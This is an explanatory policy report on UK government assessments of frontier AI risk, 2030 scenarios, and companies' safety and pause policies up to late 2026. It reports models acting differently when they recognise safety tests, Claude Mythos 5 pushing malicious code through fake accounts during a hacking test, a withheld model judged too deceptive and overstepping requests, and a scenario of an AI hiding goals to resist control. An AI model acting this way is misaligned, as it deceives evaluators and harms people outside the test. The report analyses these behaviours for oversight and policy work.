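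- **Single point of failure.** One company gains a technical lead and uses it until its model controls several key systems, or other models built on it do. These then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems that they do not fully understand, until they can no longer do without it. When something fails, they cannot contain the consequences.

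In the summary, the officials wrote that an existential threat would need systems that can avoid being switched off. That is true of misalignment but not obviously of the other two pathways. If a country's banks, hospitals and power grid all ran on one company's model, people would leave it on even if it didn't resist, because switching it off would also be a disaster. A reliable off switch would therefore address only misalignment. The discussion paper makes much the same point about handing over decisions in its account of gradual loss of control.

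The experts broadly agreed on five capabilities that would raise the risk: acting autonomously; evading shutdown or oversight, for example by copying itself to another computer; cooperating with other highly capable AI systems; situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in training or in real use; and improving itself. They disagreed about whether developers would have to build these capabilities deliberately or whether the capabilities could emerge in training. This matters for the law because Parliament can forbid companies to build a model that copies itself, but a ban works less well if nobody intended the ability and the developer discovers it afterwards. In 2023 there were no agreed tests for any of the five.

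### Present harms and possible measures

The officials argued that work on today's harms is good preparation for "some future Frontier risks", because many of those will be larger versions of present ones, such as fraud, cyberattacks, false information and biased decisions. Governments can also learn from this work which safeguards are effective. The officials said it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones.

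This is persuasive for fraud and cyberattacks, because a bank or hospital that improves its defences now will still need them later. It is less persuasive for a model that conceals its capabilities, because reducing bias in lending decisions teaches us very little about concealment. The officials did write "some", however, and they did not propose neglecting the future risks.

Possible technical measures included limiting the tools a model can use, setting tripwires that shut a system down if it behaves unexpectedly, and preventing models from evading their limits. Experts disagreed about whether these would work, partly because they could not agree on whether a future model would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown.

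The non-technical measures are closer to ordinary regulation. Governments could require developers to report when they train very large models, and to carry out safety assessments covering containment, alignment or shutdown. They could also demand transparency from development through to use. The officials did not formally recommend any of this, but their paper, which included two possible legal duties, came out just as the Prime Minister was telling the country not to rush to regulate.

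A duty to report large training runs would take developers little effort, since they already know how much computing power they are using, and it would give the government some warning. But computing power indicates a model's size rather than its danger. By the discussion paper's figures, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models unless officials kept lowering it. The GO-Science officials were concerned instead that oversight would achieve much less if only a few countries took part.

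### Five scenarios for 2030

Since the experts could not agree on what would happen, the officials wrote five scenarios, which they said were not predictions. They started from five important but very uncertain factors: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. They then tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that did not make sense. From the remaining 13, experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

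The scores in this table, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), appear in the full version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). A high score for access means many people can obtain the most advanced models.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers build highly autonomous agents; accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
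| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies' specialised AI replaces workers, and the public turns against it | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Authorities struggle with fraud and other misuse of many different systems | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what it calls AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

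The officials deliberately left good futures out of the five scenarios. They wanted policymakers to test ideas against the scenarios, and a future without serious problems would not have been much of a test. For the same reason, they wrote each scenario as if the British government had taken no new action. Most of the experts also thought that governments would have to act to deal with the risks comprehensively. The officials thought it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030, and they included a separate sketch of a positive future in the full report. The five bleak scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI will probably turn out badly. The experts also did not vote on likelihood, so the fact that one of the five scenarios includes a possible superintelligence does not mean that it has a one-in-five chance of happening.

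In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", one of the five scenarios, better designs and more computing power bring rapid progress through the mid-2020s. Near 2030 a large company launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system has a long-term memory, sets its own sub-goals and can do almost any cognitive task without special training. Most people can afford it. It helps with major health problems, some employers shorten the working week, and economic growth picks up.

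The system has also passed all the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception, and the model may be hiding something because it recognises that they are testing it. Some researchers fear that it could improve its own code and become a superintelligence that no one can control. By now businesses and households depend on it, and one company runs it, so all three pathways to catastrophe are possible at the same time.

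GO-Science gave this scenario 4 out of 5 for safety. The score makes sense only as a measure of how safe the system appears, and the scenario's central problem is that the system may not be as safe as it appears.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators can learn about real use from a safety test only if the model behaves in much the same way in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it detects nine tests out of ten, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 1% of their trials and will underestimate the problem tenfold.

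In 2023 the officials wrote that future models might learn to tell testing from real use. Models have since become much more likely to consider that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

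The 96% figure is alarming, but it does not by itself show that the tests are worthless. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its real work, it could not tell the two apart and would presumably behave the same in both. The figure would be much more worrying if the model hardly ever suspected a test in real use. It also matters whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed.

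*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent comes across a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a deceptive AI would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its results in opposite directions.

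A much smaller experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave a less comforting result. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The size of the effect may not hold elsewhere, because the work took only a couple of days and peralice chose the wording change that had been most telling in earlier experiments.

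These two results conflict less than they seem to. The added line revealed to Fable both that it was in a test and that the test was about behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen had found that knowing the purpose is what matters. If they are right, evaluators would do better to disguise what they are measuring than to hide that they are running a test.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complained that the company said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

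British testers have already encountered the knife-edge problem. In July 2026 they discovered that models had acted against real people during a hacking test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved them or because they had noticed that they were being evaluated.

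GO-Science had imagined this difficulty arising around 2030, with a system that people were calling AGI. It arose about four years earlier, in models that still have obvious weaknesses, which is another reason to think about capabilities. If tests before release become less reliable, overseers will have to rely more on monitoring models in use, which AISI found is also getting harder.

### The scenario reports of April 2025 and June 2026

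In October 2023 the officials promised the full scenarios report "shortly". Its cover is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. By then, 18 months of rapid progress had made parts of it out of date. The officials had commissioned a small study in which members of the public discussed the five scenarios, all of which were written to describe difficult futures. Unsurprisingly, the participants put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

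GO-Science published a completely rewritten set of scenarios on 15 June 2026, working with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The method is the same, but jobs are now a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and "safety" has become "security". It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", for balance. In this scenario, most people keep their jobs, the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards.

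The largest change is in what counts as slow progress. In "AI disappoints", from 2023, AI in 2030 still struggles with tasks that take several steps and usually needs close supervision. In "Slow Burn", the most cautious of the 2026 scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it took advanced AI as given and used only the three in which progress continues or speeds up.

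The most extreme scenario has changed too. In the 2023 "knife edge" scenario, nobody knows whether the system is dangerous, but in "Take-Off", from 2026, the reader knows that it is. The leading AI system has acquired goals in training that lead it to resist human control, and it hides them so well that each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. America and China are in an arms race, so officials dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical infrastructure. In the worst case, GO-Science wrote, this could pose an existential threat. In "Open Frontier", where progress is slow, operators also occasionally lose control of systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one AI agent to others.

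Among their main findings, the officials wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This sounds much stronger than "insufficient evidence to rule out", but "could" and "potentially" do not give a probability, and the officials expressly declined to estimate how likely any scenario was. The phrase "without government intervention" partly reflects the method, since all the scenarios leave out action by the British government. The change is partly one of emphasis, as the 2023 summary noted that many experts think an existential threat highly unlikely and the 2026 summary does not.

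The officials were more definite elsewhere in the 2026 report. They wrote that there is no known way to make sure models reliably do what their operators intend, and that AI will probably reach human-level ability in high-risk fields such as hacking before anyone finds one.

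## The safety policies that companies published at the government's request

In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, a smaller chatbot company, published late, and the government's list now includes seven companies.

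Donelan asked about nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, which means setting in advance the danger levels at which a developer must add safeguards or pause
- testing models, including by attacking them as an adversary would ("red teaming")
- sharing information with governments, other developers and the public
- security, especially protecting model weights from theft
- ways for outsiders to report flaws
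- labels or watermarks for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities

Alongside the policies, the UK government published a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes 42 practices under these nine headings. Officials called it "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies and wrote that the government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". They warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. This approach was consistent with Sunak's speech the day before, in which he declined to rush into regulation.

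Some items on the menu are demanding all the same, and together they go far beyond what British law required. Before training a new model, a developer would explain to the government why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk. It would also report accidents and near misses. It would give outside testers a version of the model without safeguards and let them train it further, because anyone who stole the model could remove the safeguards and retrain it.

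### How responsible capability scaling works

Of the nine areas, capability scaling is the one that might oblige a company to stop building a model. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals attack computer networks. If it followed the guide, it would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the company assesses the risk, using tests of its earlier models, outside research and expert forecasts. It can't leave this until release, because someone could steal the finished model.
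2. It sets a threshold. The officials' example was a company that wants to avoid releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. "Significantly" is too vague to test, so the company has to name observations on which different people with the same information would agree. It might decide that a model crosses the line if it breaks into a realistic copy of a corporate network, without human help, in three attempts out of ten. Officials also recommended a lower warning level (say, one in ten), so that a sudden jump in ability does not carry a model past the real threshold before anyone has prepared.
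3. It commits itself to particular safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold. These could include tighter security around the weights, filters that block hacking requests, and identity checks on customers.
4. With the safeguards in place, it assesses the risk that remains. If testers can still talk the model into writing an attack, the company needs more safeguards. It might accept the risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar standard in British safety law. It tells the government when a model reaches the threshold, and again before release.
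5. If the safeguards are not ready, it pauses training or restricts access to the model. It should have warned customers beforehand that this could happen.

Deciding in advance helps because the company makes the choice before it has a finished product and a launch date, and because outsiders can check afterwards whether it kept its word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments".

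Setting a good threshold is the hardest part. Officials conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and advised companies to consider unexpected observations and expert forecasts as well. That is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether a company took a worrying observation seriously enough as easily as they can check whether a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten. The company also has to judge the observation when it already has a launch date.

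### How the six companies scored

Within days, 15 researchers led from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had compared the six policies with the guide. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company 2 points for each of the 42 practices that its document met, 1 for each where this was unclear, and 0 for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

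| Company | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | The only published scaling policy; little on checking its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Fairly good throughout; scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Excellent security; referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Excellent safety research; scaling policy unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Strong physical security at data centres; short answers and no commitment to outside audits |
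| Meta | 48% | Good on research; weak on securing weights and monitoring misuse |

The companies tended to do worst on the three of the nine areas that the government had added: scaling, misuse and training data. Many of them had already made promises on the other six in July 2023. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse.

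The ranking is less precise than it looks. OpenAI trailed Google DeepMind and Microsoft by about one point out of 84. Every practice also counted equally, so a company could score as much for watermarking as for preparing to pause.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers scored the companies' documents rather than their conduct. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data because it apparently thought the government was asking about its users' data. Its practice may have been better than its answer suggested, and another company's may have been worse. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which led the reviewers to suspect that officials had worded that practice too vaguely.

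Meta's low score partly reflects a policy disagreement over open-source models, which the company favours. Any developer that releases such models will score poorly on practices such as monitoring misuse, however careful it is.

### Soares's criticism of the request

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, was far more pessimistic than the Cambridge reviewers. He thinks any technical work towards smarter-than-human AI carries an unacceptable risk, and he wants it halted indefinitely. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he described most of the government's requests as "fine asks" but would have given all six companies an F. He ranked the companies in much the same order as the Cambridge reviewers had, with Anthropic first and Meta last.

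He mainly complained that the request left out independent risk assessment. He suggested that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how dangerous each company was. Governments could use these estimates to decide whether a company should continue at all. He also wanted limits on computing power, monitoring of AI chips, a halt to developing better chips, and a plan for when companies say they cannot safely go further.

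The guide provided for somewhat more independence than Soares suggested. In it, officials recommended outside testers, independent audits and checks that companies were following their scaling policies. But under the guide, a company gives testers access and then decides for itself how to respond to their findings. Soares wanted people outside the company to judge the overall risk, and other outsiders to act on that judgment.

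Donelan had already called the publications "the start of the conversation", and officials admitted that the guide left out valuable measures. This is a fair answer to most of Soares's list, since nobody could have set up a panel of actuaries in a month, but a weaker answer to his point about the missing plan. He asked what would happen if the leading companies stopped because they could not proceed safely, with smaller groups close behind. The guide explains how one company might pause, but not what its competitors should do. In 2026 Anthropic gave much the same problem as its reason for no longer promising to pause.

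### Later policies and the laws that refer to them

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies like these, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Inflection had signed up in Seoul but was not among the 12.

The non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21%, and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, the median.

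SaferAI's standard is much stricter than the Cambridge review's, and its researchers described it as aspirational, so these scores do not show that policies have got worse since that review. Perhaps their most useful figure is 54%, triple the median, which a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

Most of the policies are vague about the most important decisions. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they were willing to accept. Companies can also remove voluntary thresholds. Elon Musk's company xAI included specific thresholds in a draft policy, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, did not include them.

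Lawmakers now refer to these policies. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and must then give their policies to the EU's AI Office. The code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. British officials had included a similar practice among the options they listed for companies in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a policy and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

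An awkward side effect of the Californian approach is that a company risks a fine if it breaks a promise to pause at a precise threshold, but risks very little if it promises only to consider pausing. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU deals with part of this problem by insisting on measurable levels.

### Whether companies still promise to pause

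In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting its development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions for withholding a model but not for halting its development. Meta, which came last in 2023, had some of the firmest wording. It wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

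OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's policy also had conditions for halting both release and development, although SaferAI's researchers thought its wording left the company more discretion than Meta's did.

METR made its count before 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment of September 2023, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

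The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains a much narrower promise. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider pausing".

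Anthropic's argument builds on the incentive problem that the discussion paper described. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is plausible, but any leading company could make the same argument, and if they all did, none of them would pause.

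In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see more merit in it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. It also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, an escape clause the company broadened in 2024. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They also liked the new risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

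But they worried that a report is a weaker signal than a pause. If a leading company stopped work, governments would probably pay attention, but a company can publish an alarming report and release the model anyway. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei, its chief executive, has since done so, proposing legislation in November 2026, though he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

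Some people felt misled into believing that Anthropic had bound itself to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's side accepted responsibility for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the company had made this commitment.

### OpenAI and Anthropic hold back models in 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had become the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This threshold closely resembles the cyberattack threshold that British officials had imagined, and, as intended, reaching it meant that the policy required stronger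 safeguards.

But OpenAI was changing the policy at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun the rewrite after Astra came close to the threshold. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule as a model approaches the threshold, since that is when it learns the most about whether the rule works. But that is also when the rule is most inconvenient, and unless the company explains each change, outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason mattered.

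Four weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and did more than people had asked without checking with them.

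When METR examined OpenAI's policy, the main risks in it were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, not deception or overstepping instructions. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned launch because of behaviour that its main thresholds did not cover. This supports the British officials' advice to look beyond predefined tests. It is also evidence that a company will sometimes bear the cost of holding back a model when no law requires it to. But a general "bar" is harder to check than a published threshold, and outsiders can't be confident that OpenAI will apply the same bar to its next model.

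On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The British guide had made a similar suggestion three years earlier, that developers justify a training run to the government before starting it.

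On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which had withdrawn its promise to pause, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. He may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This condition depends on the company's own judgement, unlike the testable observations in the 2023 guide.

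Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay, but investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost Anthropic much.
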